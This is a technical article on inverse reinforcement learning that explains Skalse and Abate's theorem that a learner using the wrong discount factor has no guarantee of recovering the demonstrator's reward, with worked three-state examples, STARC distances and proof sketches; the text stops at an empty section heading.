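# Inverse reinforcement learning with the wrong discount factor

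## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and where the discount factor enters

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to everything that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour but does not know the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000. It is related to revealed preference in economics, which infers shoppers' tastes from their purchases.

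The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour is observed, and the learner is the algorithm that infers a reward from that behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two purposes for building a learner. In imitation, an engineer wants a machine to do a task the way an expert does it, so the inferred reward only has to produce that behaviour. Value learning requires the reward itself to be correct, because the aim is to find out what the demonstrator actually cares about, perhaps so that a machine can later act on that person's behalf.

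The learner must assume something about how the demonstrator weighs the future. Someone who takes a small reward today over a larger one next month may not care much for the larger one, or may care a lot but be impatient, and the choice alone doesn't show which. A single number, the discount factor, represents patience, and a learner that has this number wrong will tend to mistake impatience for indifference, or the reverse.

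### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s,a,s'), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

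Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with each step of delay costing a factor of γ:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

The expected return of a policy, J(π), is the average of G over the trajectories that the policy produces. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy ordering, and whichever policy comes top is optimal. Two further quantities do most of the work in practice. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s first and following π afterwards, so that

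Q^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S')].

A star marks the same quantities under optimal behaviour, and V⋆(s) is then just the largest Q⋆(s,a) on offer in s.

A small environment from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, can be used to show how the discount factor alone changes an agent's behaviour. The agent starts at s₀ and can reach s₂, where nothing further happens, either directly or through s₁. Suppose the direct step has a reward of 1, the step to s₁ has a reward of 0, and the step from s₁ to s₂ has a reward of 1.2. Then V⋆(s₁) is 1.2, so the Q-value of going straight is 1 and the Q-value of the detour is 0 + γ × 1.2. The agent takes the detour when γ = 0.9, since its Q-value is 1.08, but goes straight when γ = 0.8, since the detour's Q-value falls to 0.96. The switch comes at γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

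### The discount factor as a planning horizon

An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the agent's horizon, meaning roughly how many steps ahead it looks. The horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99, and 1,000 for 0.999. The weight on later rewards falls gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% as much as the same reward now, and one twenty steps away counts for 12%. γ can also be interpreted as a survival probability, the chance that the process continues after each step. An agent with no impatience would then weigh future rewards in the same way, and the process would last 1/(1−γ) steps on average. "Horizon" can also mean the fixed number of steps after which some algorithms stop planning.

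A discount factor can be interpreted only if the length of a time step is known. For example, a learner that models a person in daily steps with γ = 0.99 assumes that the person values a reward a year away at under 3% of the same reward today. Errors of the same size in γ can also have very different effects. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.505 barely changes how far ahead an agent looks, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles that distance.

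### Three models of how reward becomes behaviour

To infer a reward function from behaviour, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner then looks for a reward function that the rule would turn into the observed policy. Most of the literature uses one of three such models.

The simplest behavioural model is optimality, which means that in every state the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q⋆. When actions tie, Skalse and Abate assume that the demonstrator takes each with equal probability.

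Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. The probability of an action rises with its value:

P(a in s) = exp(βQ⋆(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ⋆(s,a')),

where the sum runs over all actions a' and β is a positive number. The literature calls β a temperature, though a larger β means less noise. In the example above, with γ = 0.9, a demonstrator with β = 10 takes the detour 69% of the time, and one with β = 100 almost always.

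The third model, maximum causal entropy, has the demonstrator maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))].

H is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions, and α sets how much that counts. The solution has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β and with Q⋆ replaced by a "soft" Q-function:

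Q_soft(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γα log Σ exp(Q_soft(S',a')/α)].

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator errs now but evaluates its options as if it would never err again, whereas a demonstrator that uses the soft Q-function allows for its own later randomness. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if no connection goes wrong. An optimal agent takes the faster route, but someone who knows that they sometimes miss trains may sensibly take the direct one.

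None of the three models describes human behaviour well, and Skalse and Abate point to measurable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from such models. All three depend on γ, the first two through Q⋆ and the third directly. They also assume that the weight on a reward shrinks by the same factor at every step, which is not the case under hyperbolic discounting, a common description of human impatience.

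### Rewards that amount to the same thing

Even a learner with the right model cannot recover a unique reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data from expert demonstrations and other sources. Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because many different reward functions rank all policies identically. Three kinds of change to a reward leave that ranking unchanged.

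The first is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward R(s,a,s') by

R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

One can think of Φ as a deposit. The agent receives an advance on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Along a trajectory the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

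The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Since γ is below 1 and Φ takes finitely many values, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and their ranking is unchanged.

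With γ = 0.9, Φ(s₁) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the step to s₁ in the three-state example earns a reward of 0.9 instead of 0, and the step from s₁ to s₂ earns 0.2 instead of 1.2. The new rewards look like those of an agent that enjoys visiting s₁ for its own sake, yet the detour is still worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.08. The shaping terms cancel only because they use the same γ that weights the steps. This dependence underlies Skalse and Abate's theorem that no error in the discount factor, however small, is guaranteed to be harmless.

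S'-redistribution is any change to R that keeps the expected reward of every state–action pair the same. For example, if an action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, a reward of 4 for reaching s₁ and 0 for reaching s₂ can be replaced with a reward of 2 for reaching either. The rewards of transitions that never occur can be changed arbitrarily. Which transitions never occur depends on the transition function τ, so this equivalence depends on τ, just as shaping depends on γ.

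Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, needs no explanation. It changes the units.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, for a given τ and γ, two reward functions give the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of potential shaping with that γ, S'-redistribution with that τ, and positive scaling turns one into the other. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1−γ) in every state.

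Sharing a policy ordering is a stronger condition than sharing an optimal policy. Suppose a canteen must serve one of three dishes each day, which is a decision process with one state and three actions. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for soup, stew and salad have the same optimal policy as rewards of 3, 1 and 2, which is to serve soup every day, but they rank stew and salad differently. How much of the ordering a learner can recover depends on the behavioural model. A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, so a learner with the correct model, including the correct γ, recovers the true policy ordering. An optimal policy shows only that soup is the best dish. Skalse and Abate show that the optimality model does not fully determine the ordering in any environment larger than one state with two actions.

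### Measuring how wrong a reward is

The equivalence result identifies when an inferred reward has no error that matters. Measuring the size of an error requires a distance between reward functions. The obvious candidate is to treat each reward function as a list of numbers, one per transition, and take the Euclidean distance between the lists. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this distance can overstate or understate the difference between two rewards. R and cR rank policies identically for any positive c, but a large c puts them arbitrarily far apart. For a tiny ε, εR and −εR are almost the same list, but they rank policies in opposite orders, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

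Their remedy is a family of distances called STARC ("standardised reward comparison"), which remove the irrelevant differences between rewards before comparing them. Skalse and Abate use a three-step version for their results on discounting.

1. Canonicalise. Among all the rewards that potential shaping (with γ) and S'-redistribution (with τ) can produce from R, pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length. There is always exactly one. Call it c(R).
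2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its length, which removes the effect of scaling. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Take the Euclidean distance between the two standardised rewards and halve it.

Vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

The canteen has a single state, so potential shaping can only add a constant to all three rewards, and the shortest version is the one that averages zero. So (3, 2, 1) becomes (1, 0, −1) and (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). Both have length √2. Dividing each by √2 leaves them 1 apart, and the STARC distance is half of that, 0.5. Rewards of (35, 25, 15) would be at distance 0 from (3, 2, 1), and rewards of (1, 2, 3) would be at distance 1.

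A distance of 0 means the same policy ordering and a distance of 1 means the opposite one. Any reward that distinguishes between policies is at distance exactly 0.5 from a reward that is indifferent between all of them, so an inferred reward at 0.5 is, by this measure, as far from the truth as one that carries no information. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated) rewards. This does not quite match their formula, which puts standardised rewards at a right angle √2/2, or about 0.71, apart. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The canteen's two menus are at that angle and have something in common, since both put soup first, but 0.5 is still a large error.

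What recommends the distance is its connection to regret, the value lost by acting on the wrong reward. Suppose that R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, and that someone moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ earns at least as much under R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for some constant U, the loss under the true reward always satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂).

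The bracketed term is the gap in return between the best and worst policies under R₁, so the bound limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. They also prove a lower bound. For some positive constant L, any two rewards admit a pair of policies for which moving from π₁ to π₂ looks acceptable under R₂ but lowers J₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂). A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

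In the canteen, suppose the true rewards for soup, stew and salad are 3, 2 and 1, and the inferred rewards are 3, 1 and 2. Under the inferred rewards, tossing a coin each day between soup and stew earns 2 on average, the same as serving salad every day, so a manager relying on them would accept a switch from the first policy to the second. Under the true rewards, that switch lowers the daily average from 2.5 to 1, which is three quarters of the range from best to worst. But a manager who optimised the inferred rewards would serve soup every day and lose nothing. The regret in these theorems is therefore a strict standard, because it counts every switch the inferred rewards would permit, including many that a competent optimiser would never make. A distance of, say, 0.1 also doesn't translate directly into a percentage of value lost, since that depends on constants that vary with the environment.

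Older measures have weaker guarantees. The best known, EPIC, has a regret bound only for optimal policies, and it ignores the transition function. As a result, Skalse and Abate show, S'-redistribution alone can produce rewards that rank all policies the same way but have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. STARC distances need τ and γ as inputs, so they measure the distance between two rewards only for a given environment and discount factor.

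### Three discount factors

A discount factor therefore appears in three places, and the three values can differ. Let γ_D be the discount factor the demonstrator uses, γ_L the one the learner assumes, and γ_E the one used later to evaluate or optimise the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate keep all three separate in their theorem on discounting. The result that a learner with the right model recovers the right policy ordering holds when all three are equal.

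The three discount factors can differ for ordinary reasons. Nobody observes γ_D, and published estimates of how people discount vary fairly widely. γ_L is often chosen for convenience. Skalse and Abate remark that reinforcement learning researchers tend to choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which value produced a given policy. γ_E depends on what the reward is for. For example, someone who saves too little may want a financial adviser, human or otherwise, to take a longer view than they do.

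In the three-state example, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with γ_D = 0.8. The late reward is worth 1.2 to them, so the detour has a value of 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, against 1 for going straight, and they usually go straight. The learner assumes γ_L = 0.95 and, for simplicity, is given β and the other two rewards. It can infer the detour's value of 0.96 from how often the demonstrator makes each choice. It then divides by the wrong discount factor and estimates the late reward as 0.96/0.95, or about 1.01. The choice frequencies determine only the product of the discount factor and the late reward, so the learner underestimates the reward because it overestimates the discount factor.

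In the same environment, the errors in the discount factor and the reward cancel, so they do not harm imitation. A machine that plans with γ_L = 0.95 and a late reward of 1.01 values the detour at 0.96 and reproduces the demonstrator's choices exactly. The errors stop cancelling when the environment changes, for example when the detour gains a second step of waiting and the reward for going straight falls to 0.85. The demonstrator then values the longer detour at 0.8² × 1.2, or 0.77, and mostly goes straight, while the machine values it at 0.95² × 1.01, or 0.91, and mostly takes it. This matters to engineers as well, because one reason to imitate through a reward instead of copying the policy is to cope better with unfamiliar situations.

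Value learning aims to recover the reward itself, so inferring 1.01 when the true reward is 1.2 is already an error. Whether it leads to a bad decision depends on γ_E. With γ_E = 0.8, the demonstrator's own discount factor, the true and inferred rewards both favour going straight. With γ_E = 0.95, the detour is worth 1.14 under the true reward, which favours it, but only 0.96 under the inferred reward, which still favours going straight. An adviser using the inferred reward to take the long view on this person's behalf would then reject the option that the person's own values favour.

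## Why no error in the discount factor is guaranteed to be harmless

A learner that must infer several rewards along the same path can get them badly wrong, however small its error in the discount factor γ. In the last example, the learner already knew the other two rewards and had only one left to infer, so a small error in γ would have caused only a small error in that reward. When it assumed a γ of 0.95 instead of 0.8, it inferred a late reward of 1.01 instead of 1.2. Had it assumed 0.81, it would have inferred 1.19.

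### The 2023 result and the question it left open

Skalse and Abate proved a first version of this in 2023. They counted an inferred reward as correct if it had the same optimal policies as the true reward or, on a stricter test, the same ordering of policies. They did not yet use a distance between rewards, so any mismatch counted as failure.

The result covers every behavioural model whose policy stays the same under potential shaping of the reward with the model's own γ. Optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy all have this property. If the demonstrator follows such a model with γ_D and the learner applies it with a different γ_L, the learner is not guaranteed to recover the true optimal policies, and therefore not the true policy ordering either. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy.

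The result requires the environment's transition function to be non-trivial, meaning that in at least one state, the choice of action affects where the agent goes next. The canteen from the previous section fails this condition because every dish leads to the same next day, but almost any environment worth studying meets it. A behavioural model could be an exception to the result only if the demonstrator's behaviour depended on features of the reward that don't affect how the reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate expect few natural models to work this way.

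An exact match is a demanding standard, however. Suppose the agent in the three-state environment has a third option, a worthless direct route to s₂ with a reward of 0. The good direct route has a reward of 1, and the detour through s₁ has a reward of 0 followed by 1.115. With γ_D = 0.9, the detour is worth 1.0035, so it is narrowly the best option. A learner that assumes 0.91 and knows the other rewards infers a late reward of about 1.103. At a discount factor of 0.9, this makes the detour worth 0.992, so the learner ranks the good direct route first. Following this wrong policy loses only 0.0035, and the learner still ranks the worthless route last. Under the 2023 standard, this error counts the same as a complete reversal of the demonstrator's preferences.

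Skalse and Abate wrote that if the two discount factors are nearly equal, the inferred policy ordering will "presumably be similar" to the true one, and they recommended redoing the analysis with a distance between rewards. When they did so, they found that the presumption does not hold in general.

### A definition that allows for small errors

For the new analysis, Skalse and Abate measured errors with the STARC distance, which runs from 0 when two rewards rank policies in the same order to 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. Let g be the rule that the demonstrator uses to turn rewards into behaviour, and f the learner's model of that rule. If the true reward is R, the learner observes the policy g(R) and returns some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). Several rewards may fit, and the definition allows the learner to pick any of them.

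The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are different rules.

Condition 1 requires the reward the learner infers, R₁, to be close to the true reward, R₂, which is what anyone using the learner would want. It must hold for every such pair, so a single pair that is not close violates it.

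Condition 2 sets the same requirement for a demonstrator who follows the learner's model exactly. Although the definition concerns demonstrators who do not, Skalse and Abate include this condition to rule out success by luck. Suppose there are four possible rewards, where A and B are nearly the same, C and D are nearly the same, and the two pairs are far apart. Under f, A leads to policy 1, B and C both lead to policy 2, and D leads to policy 3. Under g, A and B lead to policy 1, while C and D lead to policy 3. If the demonstrator follows g, a learner using f would infer A from policy 1 and D from policy 3, and would be nearly right both times. It succeeds only because g never produces policy 2, from which the learner could not tell whether the reward was B or C.

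Condition 3 deals with behaviour that the learner's model rules out. If the model implies that people never randomise and the demonstrator chooses by tossing a coin, no reward fits the behaviour, and the result depends on the learner's implementation. Condition 4 is a matter of terminology, since a model that matches the demonstrator's rule is not misspecified.

### The theorem

Theorem 4 of the same paper covers any behavioural model f_γ that potential shaping with γ leaves unchanged. If γ_L ≠ γ_D, the model with γ_L is not ε-robust to misspecification with the model with γ_D. This holds for every ε below 0.5, every non-trivial transition function and every γ_E, the discount factor that the STARC distance uses to compare the two rewards. Skalse and Abate restate the result as Theorem 74 in their later, longer paper and call it counterintuitive.

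The theorem applies to any gap between γ_L and γ_D, however small. A learner that assumes 0.9000001 when the true discount factor is 0.9 loses the guarantee, as does one that assumes 0.5. A reward of zero everywhere is never more than 0.5 from the truth, so a learner with any error in γ is not guaranteed to do better than one that ignores the demonstrator.

This result concerns what a learner can guarantee. It doesn't give the probability that the learner will be far off in a particular case, and the learner may well do much better than the guarantee.

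### An example with numbers

The three-state environment shows how a tiny error in γ can do so much damage. The direct move gives a reward of 1, and the detour gives 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. The demonstrator has γ_D = 0.90, so the detour is worth 0.90 × 2 = 1.8, 0.8 more than the direct move. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1, it takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69.

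The learner assumes γ_L = 0.91. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it knows the temperature parameter and the reward for the direct move and has to infer the two rewards on the detour. Call them u for the first step and v for the second. From the demonstrator's choices, the learner can work out that the detour is worth 1.8, which gives it one equation for two unknowns:

u + 0.91v = 1.8.

Every pair of numbers that solves this equation predicts the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. Suppose someone then uses the inferred reward on the demonstrator's behalf, with the demonstrator's own discount factor, so that γ_E = 0.90. The detour is now worth u + 0.90v = 1.8 − 0.01v, while the direct move is still worth 1.

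| First step (u) | Second step (v) | Detour's value at 0.91 | Detour's value at 0.90 | Preferred at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.978 | 1.8 | 1.78 | detour |
| −7.3 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 | detour |
| −71 | 80 | 1.8 | 1.0 | tie |
| −89.2 | 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 | direct |
| −908.2 | 1,000 | 1.8 | −8.2 | direct |

The reward in the top row is nearly right. The reward with −89.2 and 100 fits the behaviour equally well, but an adviser who relied on it would send the demonstrator straight to s₂, for a true return of 1, the worst available, instead of 1.8. This environment offers only one real choice, so preferring the wrong option reverses the whole policy ordering, and its STARC distance from the true reward is 1.

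A learner with the correct discount factor would face just as much ambiguity. Its equation would be u + 0.90v = 1.8, and it too could return a huge late reward, such as −88.2 followed by 100. But at γ_E = 0.90, the detour is worth exactly 1.8 under every solution to that equation. With the wrong discount factor, the detour's value at γ_E depends on which solution the learner returns.

A smaller error in γ can still reverse the preference, but only with larger rewards. With γ_L = 0.901, the detour is worth 1.8 − 0.001v at 0.90, so the preference reverses once v exceeds 800. With γ_L = 0.9001, v must exceed 8,000. If γ_L is too low, the signs of the rewards switch. With γ_L = 0.89, for example, a reward of 90.8 followed by −100 fits the data but favours the direct move at 0.90. The theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, so it covers all of these solutions. Restricting the rewards that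 a learner may return can change the result.

### Why this happens in every environment

Potential shaping with γ_L relates all the rows in the table. Setting Φ(s₁) = −98.02 and Φ = 0 elsewhere turns the top row into the one with −89.2 and 100, because the first reward changes by 0.91 × (−98.02) ≈ −89.2 and the second by +98.02. The general proof uses the same kind of change and splits into two cases, depending on which discount factor γ_E differs from.

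**When γ_E differs from γ_D.** Start with any true reward R and add γ_DΦ(s') − Φ(s) to it. The demonstrator's behaviour stays the same, because the shaping uses its own discount factor. To see what the change does under γ_E, rewrite the added term as

γ_DΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ_EΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ_D − γ_E)Φ(s').

The bracket is potential shaping with γ_E, so it does not affect how R ranks policies under γ_E. The remaining term rewards entering states with a high Φ if γ_D is larger than γ_E, and penalises it if γ_D is smaller. Two rewards that produce identical behaviour in the demonstrator can therefore rank policies differently under γ_E.

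It is enough to use a Φ that equals X in one state s and 0 everywhere else. Let N(π) be the expected number of times that policy π enters s, with later visits discounted by γ_E. Then the leftover term adds (γ_D − γ_E) × X × N(π) to the policy's expected return. Skalse and Abate had obtained the same expression in 2023 by counting entries and exits. The shaped reward pays the agent γ_DX on each entry to s and charges it X on each exit. An exit comes one step after an entry, unless the agent started in s, so the discounted number of exits is γ_EN(π) plus the probability p of starting there. The total change in the return is

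X × [γ_DN(π) − γ_EN(π) − p] = (γ_D − γ_E) × X × N(π) − pX.

The last term is the same for every policy and cannot affect their ranking.

The first term matters only if some policies enter s more than others. Skalse and Abate call such a state controllable and prove that an environment has one if and only if its transition function is non-trivial, which is why the theorem needs its condition on the environment. In the three-state environment, s₁ is controllable, and N(π) is the probability that the agent takes the detour.

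Nothing so far limits the size of X. Suppose γ_D is larger than γ_E. If X is large and positive, the leftover term dominates R, and the best policies enter s as often as possible. If X is large and negative, the best policies enter s as rarely as possible. These policy orderings are opposite, so the distance between R₊ (with X positive) and R₋ (with X negative) can be made arbitrarily close to 1, even though both rewards lead the demonstrator to behave in exactly the same way.

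In the appendix to their 2024 conference paper, Skalse and Abate use a shorter version of the argument that leaves out R and compares a shaping term R† with −R†. The two have opposite policy orderings under γ_E, so the distance between them is 1. The supporting lemma, as printed, omits the requirement that R† distinguish between policies under γ_E, so a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy the lemma. The counting argument above supplies what is missing. Keeping R in the argument shows that the same problem arises for demonstrators with any preferences, not only for one with the reward R†, which behaves as if it had no preferences.

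The 0.5 in the theorem comes from the triangle inequality. The learner sees the policy that R₊ and R₋ have in common and returns some reward R̂. (If no reward fits, condition 3 fails and the proof is finished.) Then

d(R₊,R₋) ≤ d(R₊,R̂) + d(R̂,R₋).

The left-hand side is nearly 1, so at least one of the distances on the right must be about 0.5 or more. The learner cannot tell whether R₊ or R₋ is the true reward, so it cannot guarantee a smaller error than that. In the appendix's version the left-hand side is exactly 1, which rules out every ε below 0.5. The argument does not use γ_L. Whatever model the learner uses, the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't contain the information that someone judging with γ_E would need.

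The figure of 0.5 is, if anything, too low. After standardisation, R₊ and R₋ point in nearly opposite directions, so any inferred reward that distinguishes between policies must be at roughly a right angle or more to at least one of them. A right angle corresponds to a STARC distance of about 0.71. The learner can keep its worst-case error down to 0.5 only by returning a reward under which all policies are equally good.

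**When γ_E equals γ_D.** The leftover term is now zero, and the argument above no longer works. But γ_L differs from γ_D, so it must also differ from γ_E, and the same identity applies with γ_L in place of γ_D:

γ_LΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ_EΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ_L − γ_E)Φ(s').

With R† now built by shaping with γ_L, the learner's model predicts the same policy from R† and −R†, but the two rewards are at distance 1 under γ_E. This violates condition 2 for every ε below 1, which completes Skalse and Abate's proof.

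Condition 1 also fails. This matters because condition 2 concerns demonstrators who follow the learner's model exactly, so violating it arguably shows nothing about a wrong discount factor. The learner can add a large positive or negative multiple of R† to any reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour and get another that fits. Two such rewards can be nearly opposite, so by the triangle inequality the true reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. In the table's example, the distance reached 1.

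Since γ_L and γ_D differ, γ_E can equal at most one of them, so at least one of the two arguments always applies. A learner therefore cannot avoid the problem by evaluating rewards with its own discount factor. Suppose γ_E = γ_L = 0.91 in the example. In all the learner's solutions, the detour is worth 1.8, so the learner will recommend it. But the demonstrator's true rewards could have been 91.8 for the first step and −100 for the second. With γ_D = 0.90, these rewards also make the detour worth 1.8 and lead to the same behaviour. At 0.91, the detour is worth only 0.8, and the direct move is better.

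A learner that knows γ_D exactly faces a similar problem if someone later uses the inferred reward with another discount factor. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because γ_L and γ_D are equal, but the identity still applies. Skalse and Abate conclude that no model of this kind can guarantee that an inferred reward will carry over to a new discount factor. So the adviser in the previous section, who wanted to give the future more weight than the client did, would have had no guarantee even with a perfect estimate of the client's patience.

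### Nearly the right behaviour is not enough

With the true rewards in the example, a small error in γ hardly changes the predicted behaviour. A learner using a discount factor of 0.91 values the detour at 1.82 and predicts that the demonstrator takes it 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% at 0.90. One might object that a learner that predicts behaviour this well should recover nearly the right reward.

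But inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour, so the objection succeeds only if similar behaviour comes from similar rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that it need not under any continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, such as Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. Under these models, two rewards at distance 1 from each other can produce policies that are arbitrarily close. For example, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses almost at random under both rewards from the previous section, a tiny positive and a tiny negative multiple of the same reward.

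Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying, since few demonstrators are nearly indifferent to everything. But they show that excluding small rewards doesn't help, because one can add a large shaping term to both rewards without changing the behaviour or the policy orderings.

By this standard, even a learner with the right γ loses its guarantee when it has to estimate the demonstrator's policy from a limited number of observations. The result on discounting therefore looks less special, and the standard may be too strict, since so little can meet it. However, if the demonstrator has definite preferences and the learner has the right γ, more observations will bring a Boltzmann-rational learner closer to the true policy ordering, whereas with a wrong γ, no number of observations would remove any row from the table.

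### A wrong temperature does no harm

Some parameters, such as the temperature parameter β in the Boltzmann model, can be wrong by any amount without affecting the policy ordering that the learner recovers. The probability of an action depends only on the product βQ⋆(s,a), and Q⋆ is proportional to the reward, so a learner that assumes too large a β infers rewards that are too small. If the demonstrator's parameter is β_D and the learner assumes β_L, the learner recovers the true reward multiplied by the positive factor β_D/β_L, up to the usual potential shaping and S'-redistribution. None of these differences changes the policy ordering, so the STARC distance between the true and recovered rewards is 0.

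Suppose the learner in the example has the right discount factor but assumes β = 10 instead of 1, and now has to infer all three rewards. It could return 0.1 for the direct move and 0 and 0.2 for the detour. The detour is then worth 0.18, 0.08 more than the direct move, and multiplying that advantage by 10 gives 0.8, as before. The learner's predicted behaviour and policy ordering are both correct, although it got the temperature wrong by a factor of ten.

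Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that this holds for any error in β, even if the demonstrator's β depends on the reward function. An error in the weight α on the entropy bonus in the maximum causal entropy model is also harmless, since doubling both the reward and α leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that these are the only harmless errors in the two models if the learner has to recover the exact policy ordering.

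With the Boltzmann model, the learner can tolerate more error if it only has to recover the exact optimal policies. The demonstrator need not follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as it takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. "Best" here means best under the discount factor the learner assumes, so this tolerance does not extend to errors in γ.

The difference comes from where each parameter enters the calculation. β multiplies the values after the demonstrator has added up its future rewards, so an error in β scales them all by the same factor. γ determines how much each future reward counts in that sum, and therefore which reward functions are equivalent.

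No error in the transition function τ is guaranteed to be harmless either. Skalse and Abate prove a parallel theorem for τ, with S'-redistribution in place of potential shaping. Suppose the learner believes that an action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. It then cannot distinguish rewards of 4 and 0 for the two outcomes from rewards of −96 and 100, since both pairs average 2. If the true probabilities are 49% and 51%, the first pair averages 1.96 and the second 3.96.

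## What the theorem assumes, and when the error stays small

A learner with a slightly wrong discount factor may still infer a nearly correct reward. The theorem only rules out a guarantee of this for learners that may return rewards of any size. If people can accept less than a guarantee, or can exclude very large rewards, the error is often small. What they use the reward for also matters.

### One bad pair of rewards

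A single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail the definition of ε-robustness, even if almost every other inference would be nearly right. Skalse and Abate raise this objection in an appendix and reply that a worst-case standard makes sense for someone who doesn't want to assume anything about the true reward, or about which of the fitting rewards the learner will choose. Anyone willing to make such assumptions can apply the same definition to a smaller set of rewards.

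If the true reward comes from a known probability distribution, we can choose a set of likely rewards that contains it with probability at least 1 − δ, and build the learner to return a reward from this set whenever one fits. If the model is ε-robust within the set, the inferred reward will be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The set might contain all rewards below some level of complexity, or all sufficiently sparse ones, meaning rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

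In the three-state example from the previous section, the direct move has a reward of 1, the detour has rewards of 0 and then 2, γ_D is 0.90 and γ_L is 0.91. Suppose that for 95% of demonstrators every reward lies between −10 and 10, and that the learner keeps to the same range. At γ_E = 0.90, the learner misjudges the detour by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. For at least 95% of demonstrators, it ranks the two routes correctly unless they prefer one to the other by less than 0.1. The likely set would also have to exclude these nearly indifferent demonstrators, because a tiny error can reverse their ranking.

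This argument restricts both the true reward and the reward the learner returns. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate consider each restriction separately and argue that neither would change their results much on its own. If only the learner's reward is restricted, say by a preference for small rewards, and γ_E differs from γ_D, the triangle-inequality argument from the previous section still applies, because it holds for whichever reward the learner returns.

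If only the true reward is sure to be modest, a learner with no preference for modest rewards may still return an extreme one. Skalse and Abate stress that this can happen with every true reward, since each has a counterpart that explains the behaviour equally well but ranks policies very differently. Arguing that troublesome true rewards are rare is therefore not enough.

Skalse and Abate also suggest that a more lenient distance than STARC might allow weaker guarantees. It would have to be very lenient, because the learner that returned −89.2 and 100 for the two steps of the detour got the best route wrong, and so would fail even a test that checked only the best policy.

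### How large the rewards have to be

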